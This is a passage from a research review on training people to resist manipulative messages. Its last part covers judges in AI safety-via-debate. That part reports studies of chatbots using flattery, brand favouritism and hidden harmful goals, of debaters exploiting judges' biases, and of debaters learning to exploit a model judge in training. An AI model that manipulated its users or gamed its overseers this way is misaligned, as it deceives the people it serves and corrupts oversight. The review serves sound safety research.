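These participants then read 20 real tweets attacking climate science or climate policy. One comparison group read only the tweets, and another read neither the texts nor the tweets. None of the texts taught readers about a rhetorical technique, so the study provides little evidence about technique-based training. It does show how far a warning can protect beliefs against repeated attack.

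Compared with people who read nothing, those who read only the tweets felt worse about climate action by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.33 standard deviations. Their belief that climate change is real fell by 0.19 standard deviations. They also did less of a tedious number-checking task that the researchers rewarded by having trees planted.

The texts gave almost no protection. Spampatti and colleagues could rule out benefits of 0.20 standard deviations or more for feelings about climate action and for belief in climate change. Five of the six texts had made readers more motivated to resist persuasion, as forewarning is supposed to do in inoculation theory, so motivation alone was evidently not enough. An exploratory analysis suggests that the texts worked briefly. After the first tweet, people who had read any of the six felt much as they had before, while people who had read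 none already felt worse. By the twentieth tweet, the texts no longer gave a clear advantage. Testing a lesson with one manipulative message may therefore overestimate how well it protects people who see many.

The text about accuracy was the exception on one measure, a task at the end in which participants sorted 20 statements about the climate into true and false. The tweets had reduced the average number of correct answers by about 0.3, and the accuracy text added about 0.36, roughly offsetting the loss. It improved participants' ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.17 standard deviations without making them more likely to call everything false. Most of the gain came from false statements that argued against climate action.

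This agrees with the experiments by Pennycook and colleagues. All six texts contained a warning, but only the one that also told people to judge accuracy made them better at judging it. The gain was small and came from a single text. Nobody in the study learned a technique, so the result cannot show whether technique-based training would have added anything.

### Misleading headlines from one's own side

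People may also fail to use a skill because they trust the speaker. In *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups*, Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024) asked 657 visitors to the *Bad News* website to rate the reliability of headlines on a seven-point scale before and after playing the game. One group saw misleading headlines under the logo of a left-leaning outlet such as CNN, another saw them under the logo of a right-leaning outlet such as Fox News, and a third saw no source.

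Before the game, participants gave misleading headlines an average rating of 3.36 when the headlines seemed to come from their own political side, 3.02 when they seemed to come from the other side and 2.91 when they had no source. After the game, these ratings fell by 0.64 points for headlines from the participant's own side and 0.52 for those from the other side. Across all groups, discernment improved by 0.48 points (d = 0.33), while ratings of true headlines fell only slightly, from 4.98 to 4.84.

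After playing the game, players in Traberg and colleagues' study were more doubtful of misleading headlines in general, but a source from their own side still helped a headline about as much as before. Compared with having no source, the logo of such a source gave a headline an advantage of 0.45 points before the game and 0.48 after it. Traberg and colleagues conclude that players were no longer more susceptible to misinformation from their own side than from the other, but their figures support a weaker claim. The gap between the two sides narrowed from 0.34 to 0.22 points, and although the remaining gap was not significant, their own analysis favoured the view that the game worked equally well whatever the source.

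Even the general improvement is uncertain, because the study had no untrained group and everyone rated the same headlines twice. Participants also chose their own group by picking a number from one to three, which is not random and produced groups of 374, 126 and 157. The headlines were not political, and loyalty to one's own side probably matters more for political headlines.

### What to test besides recognition

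A trainer can test all three achievements on the same people if the questions about techniques come last, because trainees who have answered one of those questions know what the test is about.

The test could open with an ordinary task in which trainees read 40 messages about the lead in the school's water, choose which to pass on to a colleague who has to decide what to do, and give a one-line reason for each choice. Only a few of the messages should be manipulative, with several techniques among them, and some of the honest messages should be angry with good cause. Graders need to read the reasons because the choices alone don't show whether a trainee noticed a message's wording. The graders should not know which trainees took the course.

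Next, trainees could rate how likely each claim is to be true. The messages should include true and false claims in both calm and heated wording, as in the four versions of the water story. If trainees lower their ratings for every heated message, true or false, they have learned to notice emotion but not what to do about it. The trainer could also put source names on some messages and swap the names between trainees, so that the same words appear to come from a friendly source for some and a hostile one for others. A random half of the trainees could have a reminder about accuracy on the page throughout, which would show how much trainees depend on it.

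Detecting a change in behaviour takes far more people than detecting a change in recognition. A trainer needs about 65 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the emotional-language video's effect on recognition (d = 0.49). For the same chance of detecting the effect on sharing that Wang and colleagues found in their easiest feed (d = 0.16), the trainer needs about 610 people in each group. Trainers can't tell from one class of 30 whether a course changes what people do unasked, so they would have to give the same test in many classes and combine the results.

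## Keeping the effect from fading

Most of the trials described so far tested people within minutes of the lesson. A trainer also needs to know how quickly the effect fades and when to refresh it. The five-month result from Instagram does not show this, because it came from new samples. The best evidence comes from *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, in which Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) describe five experiments with 11,759 Americans. They tested a text, the *Bad News* game and the emotional-language video for up to about a month. Some participants also had a booster session after eight to ten days to refresh the training.

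### How fast three lessons faded

The text experiment had 1,825 participants and dealt with a single false claim rather than a technique. Some participants read a message that stated the scientific consensus on climate change and warned about a misleading petition against it. Immediately, 8 days or 29 days later, participants read the petition and estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept that humans are changing the climate. The correct answer is 97 percent. In the groups tested immediately, the petition lowered estimates by about 5 points among people who had not read the message, while estimates rose by about 7 points among those who had.

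In the game experiment, 674 people rated the reliability of misleading posts. In the last of three video experiments, 2,220 people rated how manipulative posts were, and the researchers calculated discernment. The video was a 30-second version of the one from the 2022 trials. The table gives the difference, as Cohen's d, between people who had the lesson without a booster and people who did not have the lesson.

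| Lesson | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the climate consensus | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Emotional-language video | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 |

A half-life, the time an effect takes to shrink by half, is a convenient summary of such figures. If an effect loses the same fraction of its size every day and falls from d₀ to d₁ in t days, then

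half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(d₀ / d₁).

For the game, this gives 9 × 0.693 / ln(0.779 / 0.244), or about 5 days. For the video, it gives 29 × 0.693 / ln(0.295 / 0.230), or about 81 days.

Both results are very rough. Given the margin of error, the game's effect after 9 days could be anywhere from just below zero to 0.50, so it may have already disappeared or may have a half-life as long as 14 days. The video's effect after 29 days could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.37, so its half-life could be as short as 17 days, or the effect may not have faded.

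The text experiment measured the effect at three points, and a single half-life does not fit the averages. The effect shrank quickly at first, with a half-life of about 8.5 days over the first 8 days, and then more slowly, with a half-life of about 47 days between day 8 and day 29. At the initial rate, it would have fallen to 0.07 by day 29, but it was still 0.28. Each measurement has a margin of error of nearly 0.2, so chance could explain part of the slowdown, but forgetting often follows this pattern. Hermann Ebbinghaus published the classic measurements of forgetting in 1885.

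If the other lessons also fade quickly at first and then more slowly, the half-lives for the game and the video differ less than they appear to. The game's figure covers only the first nine days, when most of the loss probably occurs, while the video's figure averages a fast early loss with a slower later one. The early loss is also evidence against the argument, made by some inoculation researchers, that a lesson's effect might grow in the following days because people need time to absorb it.

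The figures cannot show which format's effect lasts longest, because participants did different tasks. The text gave readers the answer to the question they would face later, so they only had to remember one fact. Players of *Bad News* had to apply what they had learned to posts on various subjects. Only the video experiment measured discernment. The researchers judged *Bad News* players only by their ratings of misleading posts, so part of what faded may have been suspicion rather than skill.

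### Whether the video alone lasts a month

Maertens and colleagues give two seemingly incompatible accounts of how long the video's effect lasts. They write in the abstract that it can last for a month, but in the discussion that the effects of the game and the video lost significance within two weeks unless people had a booster.

The month-long effect comes from the final video experiment, so the less favourable statement must be based on the two earlier ones, whose detailed results are in the paper's supplement. In the first, with 2,219 people, each participant took the test only once, either immediately or about two weeks later. The second, with 4,821 people, tracked the effect of the 30-second video over 4, 10 and 30 days. In the final experiment, everyone took the test immediately after the video and again on day 29, so they had already practised on ten posts before the second test.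 Maertens and colleagues count this early test as a booster and cite the contrast between the first and final video experiments as evidence.

If this explanation is right, 0.23 is the combined effect of the video and the test that followed it. Someone who sees the video when it runs as an advertisement, and never has to use the lesson, may lose any measurable benefit within two weeks.

The explanation is plausible, but no experiment randomly assigned people to take or skip the early test. The participants in the final experiment were also older, with an average age of 53, compared with 46 in the two before it. Of the 5,703 people whose first test counted in the final experiment, only 2,220 completed all three sessions on schedule. The immediate effect of 0.30 comes from the larger group and the later effect of 0.23 from those who stayed. If the people who stayed had learned more to begin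 with, the effect faded by more than the drop from 0.30 to 0.23.

### Tests as practice

An earlier study of *Bad News*, *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021), raised the possibility that tests prolong the effect. In the first of its three experiments, people played *Bad News* or Tetris and rated the same kinds of headlines five times over about three months. In the second, participants rated headlines before the game, immediately after it and about two months later.

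Average ratings of fake news on a seven-point scale fell further among *Bad News* players than among Tetris players, according to the paper's *Supplemental Materials* (2020).

| | Immediately after the game | At the last test |
|---|---|---|
| Five tests over three months (118 people) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Three tests over two months (110 people) | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The effect did not fade at all when participants were tested repeatedly, but about two-thirds of it disappeared when they were not. Ratings of headlines that used emotional language followed the same pattern. The two experiments recruited different people, so testing may not be the only reason the results differed.

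People who see the same headlines repeatedly might remember their earlier answers. To check this, the third experiment used a different set of headlines at the last test. The 87 *Bad News* players rated the new fake headlines at 2.79 on average, compared with 2.83 for the earlier set immediately after the game. This suggests that they were not just repeating earlier answers, but there was no untrained group to show whether the two sets were equally hard to believe.

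Repeated tests may also make people warier of honest news. In the experiment with five tests, the average rating of real news fell from 5.71 to 5.18 among *Bad News* players, but also from 5.85 to 5.47 among people who had only played Tetris. The test included only three real headlines, and the researchers consider that part of it unreliable. Still, the drop is another reason to include feedback and plenty of honest messages in any test used as practice.

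Retesting also makes the game's 2025 result harder to interpret. Players took only one test after the game, but the untrained group took all three. If the extra tests made untrained people more doubtful of misleading posts, the gap between the groups would be too small at the later tests, making the game's effect appear to fade slightly faster than it did.

### Why memory predicted lasting effects better

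McGuire thought resistance depended on people's motivation to prepare a defence. If so, the effect should fade as that motivation weakens. Maertens and colleagues compared this account with one in which the effect fades because people forget what they learned. They also considered a combination, in which motivation helps people learn the lesson and memory determines how long the effect lasts.

They measured memory with 12 questions about the lesson, eight yes-or-no and four multiple-choice. One question about the video asked which change of wording it had used as an illustration, such as turning a "serious accident" into a "horrific accident". To measure motivation, they asked people to rate their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7. For the video, the statements were that thinking about emotionally manipulative language motivated them to resist misinformation, made them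 feel ready to argue against emotional headlines, and made them want to defend their attitudes. The wording is in the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' comments and the researchers' replies.

Memory was the strongest predictor of resistance for all three kinds of lesson. Motivation also predicted resistance in the text and video experiments. In the game experiment, motivation was related to memory but had no significant effect of its own.

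After 29 days, people who had read the text or played the game remembered more than untrained people but were no more motivated to resist misinformation. Motivation therefore cannot explain any lasting improvement in how they judge messages. Memory is also more directly useful for the task, because a person who wants to resist manipulation still needs to remember what to look for.

The memory test predicted resistance even though its answers were less consistent with one another than those on the motivation measure. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and is usually between 0 and 1, was 0.57 to 0.66 for memory and 0.81 to 0.90 for motivation. Random error in a test usually weakens its relationship with other measures, so the true link between memory and resistance may be stronger than the results suggest.

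But the researchers did not assign people to remember or forget. Someone who watches a video attentively will probably remember more of it and also rate posts more carefully, even if remembering it does not cause the careful ratings. The experiments were also a weak test of motivation, since none of the boosters raised it, and they do not show what raising it would do.

*Apprehensive or Motivational Threat?* (Amazeen, Krishna and Su, 2026), a survey of 1,150 American adults, however, found that apprehension was crucial to resisting disinformation about COVID-19 and genetically modified organisms, while the motive to resist had no influence. This is the opposite of the recent view Compton described, in which threat works by motivating people rather than frightening them. The role of threat in a first lesson therefore remains unsettled, but there is better evidence that memory explains why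 the effect lasts.

### Which booster to use

If the effect fades because people forget what they learned, a booster that repeats the content should work better than one that only repeats the warning. The final video experiment tested this by randomly assigning people to a second video about nine days after the first. One group saw the original again. Another saw a memory reminder, which explained the technique without the warning or the emotional music. A third saw a threat reminder, which had emotional music and warned of manipulative content but didn't explain the technique. Everyone else saw an unrelated control video.

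By day 29, the effect on discernment, compared with people who had seen no training, was 0.23 for people who had only the first video, 0.44 with the memory reminder, 0.26 with the threat reminder and 0.25 with the repeated video. All four effects were statistically significant, including the one without a booster, so these comparisons do not show that a booster helped. Testing that requires comparing each booster group with the people who had only the first video.

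Maertens and colleagues do not report those comparisons for discernment, so the figures here are rough calculations from their other statistics. The memory reminder added 0.21 to the effect of the single video, with a margin of error of about 0.13. The threat reminder added 0.03 and the repeated video added 0.02, neither distinguishable from zero.

The memory reminder was also ahead of the repeated video by 0.19 and of the threat reminder by 0.18, with the same margin of error. Each difference is significant on its own. But five groups allow ten comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely. A standard correction for this widens the margin to about 0.18. The advantage over no booster remains significant, the advantage over the repeated video is barely significant, and the advantage over the threat reminder is too close to the margin to tell.

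A memory reminder is therefore the best choice on current evidence, but its advantage over other boosters needs replication. With an effect size of 0.44, the average trained person scores higher than about 67 percent of the untrained group, compared with 59 percent for an effect size of 0.23.

The test of the threat reminder may not have been fair. John Banas, one of the referees, pointed out in the *Peer Review File* that alarm is supposed to make people engage with a counterargument, but the reminder video didn't include one. The researchers accepted the point. Trainers can conclude that a warning alone is a poor refresher, but not that a warning followed by an explanation is useless.

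Boosters for the text and game had much clearer effects on memory than on resistance. The next table compares people who had a booster with people who had only the first lesson, again after 29 days. The effects on discernment in the video experiment come from the rough calculations above.

| Booster | Gain in memory (d) | Gain in resistance or discernment (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Text, repeated | 0.74 | 0.19 (not significant) |
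| Five-minute version of *Bad News* | 0.54 | No reliable gain |
| Video, repeated | 0.33 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Video, memory reminder | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Video, threat reminder | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |

The repeated video improved memory slightly more than the memory reminder did but left discernment almost unchanged, which suggests that remembering the lesson better is not enough. Chance could explain some of this result. It may also be that watching the same video twice helps people recall its details, which raises their memory scores, while a new explanation helps them understand the technique. If so, a booster should teach the technique again with fresh examples, and researchers should test its success with new messages, not a quiz about the lesson.

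Time spent on long first lessons may be better spent on boosters. In the first video experiment, a 30-second video on emotional language worked about as well as the full version of nearly two minutes. But in the European survey, the short video on scapegoating did worse than the longer one, so half a minute may not be enough for every technique.

### A retraining schedule

These results support a schedule like the one below for a group that has agreed to take a course. The right-hand column shows how much of the schedule is based on direct evidence.

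| Time | Session | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Lesson, then a test on new messages with feedback | Results lasted longer with early or repeated tests, but in comparisons that were not randomized |
| About day 10 | Short reminder that explains the technique again | One randomized experiment with the emotional-language video |
| About day 30 | Test on new messages with feedback | Extrapolation from the repeated tests of *Bad News* players |
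| Months 2 and 3 | Another test, with a reminder for anyone whose judgment has slipped | Extrapolation from the same experiment |
| Every three months after that | The same | No direct evidence |

The evidence best supports a reminder on day 10, but the experiment did not compare dates. The text lost about half of its effect within eight days, so an earlier reminder might prevent more of the loss, while a later one might do more to slow forgetting afterwards. A trainer with enough people could compare dates by randomly assigning half to get the reminder on day 5 and half on day 15, then testing everyone on day 30.

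Nobody knows whether several boosters make the effect last for many months. Maertens and colleagues expect forgetting to level off after repeated boosters, as it does in other kinds of learning, and they told the referees that more than five would very likely extend the effect for months. But none of their participants had more than one booster. A referee also objected to calling 30-day effects "long-term". They replied that memory researchers use the term for anything longer than a few seconds, but someone planning a year of training needs evidence that covers a year.

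The schedule also depends on trainees coming back. About 60 percent of participants in the final video experiment were missing from its last results, even though they earned rewards for taking part. Employers can hold the sessions during work hours, but public campaign organizers can only show another advertisement and hope that some of the same people watch it.

Tests given after the first month should include an untrained group that takes them equally often, because practice alone can change people's ratings. They should also include some of the unprompted tasks described in the previous section. Participants in the experiments on fading always rated the posts or reported a belief when asked to, so the results do not show how long people keep using a lesson without being asked.

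## Whether the training fits the judges of AI debates

Most of the trainees described so far judged posts and headlines meant for the general public. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person has the narrower job of deciding which answer is right. Researchers hope to use these verdicts to train AI systems on questions that people can't answer well alone. If a debater can win through heated language instead of better reasons, training on the verdicts will reward it. Teaching judges to recognize manipulation techniques might therefore help.

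### How an AI debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It has four steps:

1. Two equally capable AI systems each take a different answer to the same question.
2. They make short statements supporting their own answer and attacking the other one.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. The winner earns a reward in training, so over many debates both systems come to favour whatever convinces the judge.

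The hope is that the truth will usually convince the judge, because a false claim should be harder to defend than to refute. Suppose the question is whether the water company knew about the lead in January. A debater that denies it must explain away the January test result, while its opponent only has to point to it. The judge doesn't have to search the company's records, because the opponent has an incentive to do so.

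The 2018 proposal also states this idea mathematically, as "DEBATE = PSPACE". PSPACE is a class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in the class, which probably includes many that the judge could not solve alone. But the judge in this result makes no mistakes, and Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledged that the theory leaves out important considerations. Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits, and they had not yet tested debate in ordinary language with human judges.

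Questions of value are harder to study. Suppose the debaters agree on every date and test result but disagree about whether the company should have told parents before repeating the test. The answer depends on how much a parent's right to know matters compared with the risk of a false alarm. No record can settle that, so researchers can't count a judge's mistakes or give feedback on a verdict. They can still check whether verdicts change when one side's wording changes but its reasons stay the same. Anger may also be a fair part of the argument, as it was in the parents' post.

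Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that only experiments can resolve uncertainties about human reasoning, emotion and bias. They added, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, that problems on the human side may appear only in realistic settings, such as discussions of value-laden questions. They wanted this work to go ahead without waiting for better AI systems. Yet the main experiments with human judges have used questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) covered subjective questions, but its judge was a language model.

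### Preparing people for persuasive chatbots

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have taught debate judges to recognize manipulation techniques and then checked their verdicts. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) makes a theoretical case for using inoculation to prepare people to deal with AI systems. The closest tests involve people talking to a single chatbot.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared training people beforehand with warning them during the conversation. The researchers asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. At fixed points in each task, the chatbot used five manipulative tactics, including flattery, favouring one brand and claiming human experiences. For example, it described one hotel warmly and another in a single plain sentence, although the first cost more and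 had lower ratings. The researchers recorded whether people went along with the chatbot's suggestions.

Before they began, two groups read a briefing that defined the five tactics, and one of them also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Neither briefing significantly reduced the share of suggestions that people followed. In two other groups, an animated dog barked whenever a separate AI model detected a tactic. People who could dismiss the warning followed 53.7 percent of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7 percent in the group without help. Those who had to write a reply before continuing followed 63.0 percent, which was not significantly different from the group without help.

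This is the best available evidence on whether teaching tactics in advance protects people from a persuasive AI system, and it is discouraging but weak. With about 30 people in each group, a simple comparison of two groups would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. None of the five videos tested in 2022 clearly exceeded that, even on recognition. The briefings may also have taught less well than the videos, and the tactics did not include outrage or scapegoating.

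Participants in this experiment could also flag any message they thought manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one. The warnings that changed people's choices did not lead them to flag more messages or report more awareness of manipulation. If the same is true of debate judges, a test of technique recognition will not show whether their verdicts have improved.

A longer lesson worked better. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had participants play a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated model answers and chose the responses that would earn the highest reward. They also wrote persuasive messages and saw how models use emotional appeals and personal details. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that asked for a donation to charity, asked for money without giving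 a cause, or recommended hotels.

The odds of being persuaded were 42 percent lower after the role-play. If the chatbot would otherwise have persuaded half of the people, it would then persuade about 37 percent. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the lesson taught much more than techniques. Persuasion also fell in the charity scenario, where Fan and colleagues considered the request ethical. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a general reluctance to do what a chatbot asks.

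A plain warning may achieve about as much. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested one in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which has not yet been peer reviewed. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, they told some participants that language models can have motives besides accuracy and may present information selectively. Participants then discussed a political issue with a model instructed to change their view. The warning reduced the change in participants' views by 48 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Telling people which way the model would argue had no detectable further benefit. The warning did not significantly reduce participants' general trust in AI.

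Debate judges may gain less from such a warning, because they already know from the task that each debater wants to win. The measure also suits voters better than judges. A smaller shift in opinion shows resistance to persuasion, whether or not the model was right, but a judge whose opinion shifts less may have ignored the better argument. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings can reduce the influence of manipulative AI systems while preserving the benefit of accurate ones.

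Labels shown during the conversation had the largest effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that names the emotional tactic in a chatbot's reply, highlights the wording and explains what the chatbot may be trying to achieve. Among 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, those with the interface moved 78 percent less towards that goal than those without it. Because the interface revealed both tactics and hidden goals, the experiment can't show which information helped. It also can't show how the labels would affect trust in an honest chatbot, because every participant talked to a manipulative one.

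### How judges with prior beliefs respond to debate

Training has to improve on whatever protection a debate already gives. Researchers usually measure that protection against consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that later results were mixed when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

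Those early experiments did not cover subjects on which judges already held strong opinions, so Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose claims about COVID-19 for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. Each judge rated a claim as true or false, took part in a debate or a consultancy, and then rated the claim again. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The debaters were two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o that received the relevant scientific sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds.

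Carro and colleagues measured beliefs about ten less familiar subjects, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules. They arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over a related specific claim. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Across all conditions, the experiments used judgments from 507 people, who each saw only one debate or consultancy.

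| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| COVID-19, sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Ten scientific subjects | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' table, debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. They emphasize that debate's advantage over consultancy was greatest among the mainstream judges, but this seems to be because consultancy misled those judges and helped the sceptics. Debate's lead over consultancy among sceptics was not statistically significant.

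A debate opponent seems to protect judges partly by keeping them from abandoning correct answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6 percent of debates. When a consultant argued against a judge who had started out right, the judge kept the right answer only about half the time. These judges had no training in rhetoric, yet hearing the other side prevented many of these switches.

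Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate. Their average Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Always saying 50 percent would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

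The 2026 result is less certain than a 16-point rise makes it seem. Based on the reported percentages, there were about 92 judges in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy, and the two groups began ten points apart. In the final answers alone, debate led by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15. The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant, but the lead over consultancy could be due to chance.

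Judges can also do better without learning anything about rhetoric. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of several human judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Discussion among the judges added nothing. Individual judges who reported at least 85 percent confidence were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judges, but only about a quarter of the judgments reached that level of confidence. The benefit of a course for judges is worth comparing with the benefit of asking more people.

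Language models could also replace the human judges. Rahman and colleagues found that models given human-like profiles judged the COVID-19 debates correctly 78.5 percent of the time, more often than people did. But in Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped some models and harmed others. Whether to use human judges, and therefore whether to train them, remains an open question.

### What manipulative wording does to a verdict

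Unlike the studies of prior beliefs, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately made one debater manipulative. In debates about four detective stories, one AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers left one side's arguments alone and rewrote the other's to make them longer, add jargon, use logical fallacies or exploit anchoring, people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first. They did this in turn for the correct side and the wrong side, so they could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

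Each of the 369 judges read one debate, turn by turn, and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. To analyse the verdicts, Liu and colleagues used a logistic model:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + βX.

Here p is the probability that the judge chooses the first speaker. X is 1 if the first speaker has the manipulative style, −1 if the second speaker has it and 0 if neither does. The number α measures how attractive the first speaker is without manipulation, and β measures how strongly the manipulative style attracts the judge. The effect on verdicts is half the difference between p when X is 1 and p when X is −1.

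Judges chose the first speaker 67 percent of the time when that speaker was manipulative and 50 percent of the time when the second speaker was. The reported effect of manipulation is about half that difference, 8.6 points, with a margin of error of just under six points. Manipulation changed roughly one verdict in twelve, even though an opponent could answer it.

The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers kept only debates in which the manipulation swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary manipulative writing might have less effect. But a system trained through thousands of debates might learn more effective manipulation. None of the styles relied on outrage, so its effect on debate judges remains unknown.

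After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed bias and on which side. The 30 percent who correctly identified the manipulative side had chosen it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. If noticing the manipulation caused this difference, it removed almost all of the manipulative side's advantage. In that case, training that raised the share of judges who noticed from 30 to 60 percent would reduce the overall advantage from about 8.5 points to 4.

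That calculation is optimistic. The researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and someone who has already rejected a side may be more likely to call it biased. Attentive judges may also be better at both noticing style and following evidence. The manipulative side was right half the time, so judges who turn against it are not necessarily more accurate. Judges need to ignore the style and assess the argument.

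Attention to evidence was more strongly linked to accuracy. Among the 242 judges who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. This is also a correlation, and physical evidence may be an especially good guide in detective stories. The result still suggests that a lesson for judges should spend at least as much time on checking claims as on spotting techniques.

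### How AI systems persuade

The value of the training depends on what a persuasive debater would do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, compared AI systems with skilled persuaders, including professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. In four experiments covering 18,978 conversations, the AI systems were reliably more persuasive. The human experts lost even when they chose the issue, researched it beforehand, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

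Several results suggested that the AI systems won by supplying more information more quickly. The clearest result came from the experts' rematches, after they had practised against the system that beat them and seen what it would have said at key moments. They still lost to the unrestricted system, but they could tie with one limited to human speed and message length.

If debaters persuade judges mainly in this way, training on outrage and scapegoating covers a small part of the risk. This is an inference, because the experiments measured one-to-one persuasion, not judges' verdicts. Both debaters can produce information equally fast, so speed gives neither an advantage. But the judge may be unable to check so many claims, and the debater with the more convincing list could then win. A lesson on emotional wording would not help the judge with a calmly worded list of real but selectively chosen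 facts.

Emotional tactics could still matter. Smith and colleagues cite research in which language models that were told only to be persuasive used flattery, emotional appeals and false authority. Debaters may also have more opportunity to use outrage on questions of value than on factual claims, because the dispute itself is about what people should condemn. No experiment has yet compared questions of value with factual ones.

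### Reasons to expect the skill to carry over

Judging a debate is more like answering the survey questions on which the training works best than like scrolling through a feed. A judge is given a particular text to evaluate, knows that each side is trying to win and has time to reread. The emotional-language video mostly failed to change what people shared in a simulated feed, where they had to remember the lesson while doing something else.

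Judges are also a small group with an ongoing job, so an employer can give them booster sessions and reminders, which a public campaign rarely can. When questions have known answers, the employer can give judges feedback on every verdict.

These are good reasons to expect training to have a larger effect on judges than on the public, but they are inferences from studies of other tasks. Liu and colleagues' judges had some of the same advantages, since they did a practice round with feedback, had to spend a minimum time on each turn and earned money for being right, but manipulation still influenced their verdicts. Attention is evidently not enough to prevent this. Training might help, but the study doesn't show that it would.

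### Debaters that change their tactics

Unlike a misleading post, a debater in training can switch techniques once judges learn to recognize one. The benefit of teaching judges to recognize a technique therefore depends on how effective the next-best one is. Suppose, with invented figures, that outrage raises a debater's chance of winning by 8 percentage points and jargon raises it by 7. If a course reduces the effect of outrage to 2 points, debaters that use outrage will start losing to those that use jargon, and their training will favour jargon. The advantage available from manipulation will have fallen only from 8 points to 7.

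Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which debaters learned to exploit a language model judge during training, although debate also improved accuracy in mathematics. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which styles to use, so their experiment doesn't show whether systems would discover such styles on their own. It is reasonable to expect debaters to adapt to human judges too, but nobody has measured how quickly this would happen or whether retraining the judges could keep up.

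A course can still be useful if debaters adapt to it. If judges' resistance forced debaters to give up outrage, and only better evidence could effectively replace it, the course would have worked. Adaptation is most likely to undermine a course that teaches a short, fixed list of techniques, because debaters can still use manipulative techniques that aren't on the list.

### False charges of manipulation

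Training may also make a judge more vulnerable to unfounded accusations of manipulation. Suppose one debater argues, "The company knew in January that children were drinking lead, and it kept quiet until April." The other answers that this is fearmongering intended to stop the judge from thinking clearly. An untrained judge might ignore the complaint, but a judge who has learned to treat such wording as a warning sign may distrust the argument even if its dates are correct.

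No experiment has tested whether the training makes judges more likely to believe a debater who falsely accuses an opponent of manipulation, but earlier results make it plausible. After the 50-second scapegoating video, viewers attached a manipulation label to honest statements more often. They did so without encouragement, whereas a debater could suggest the label and argue for it. The judge's own opinions might increase the risk, since people more easily believe a charge against a side they already dislike.

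The accused debater can expose a false charge of manipulation by pointing to the January test result, restating its case in neutral words and showing that the conclusion still follows. The charge then counts against the debater that made it. AI debate generally relies on this mechanism, and a judge who has learned to ask whether the anger fits the facts should be well prepared to follow the answer.

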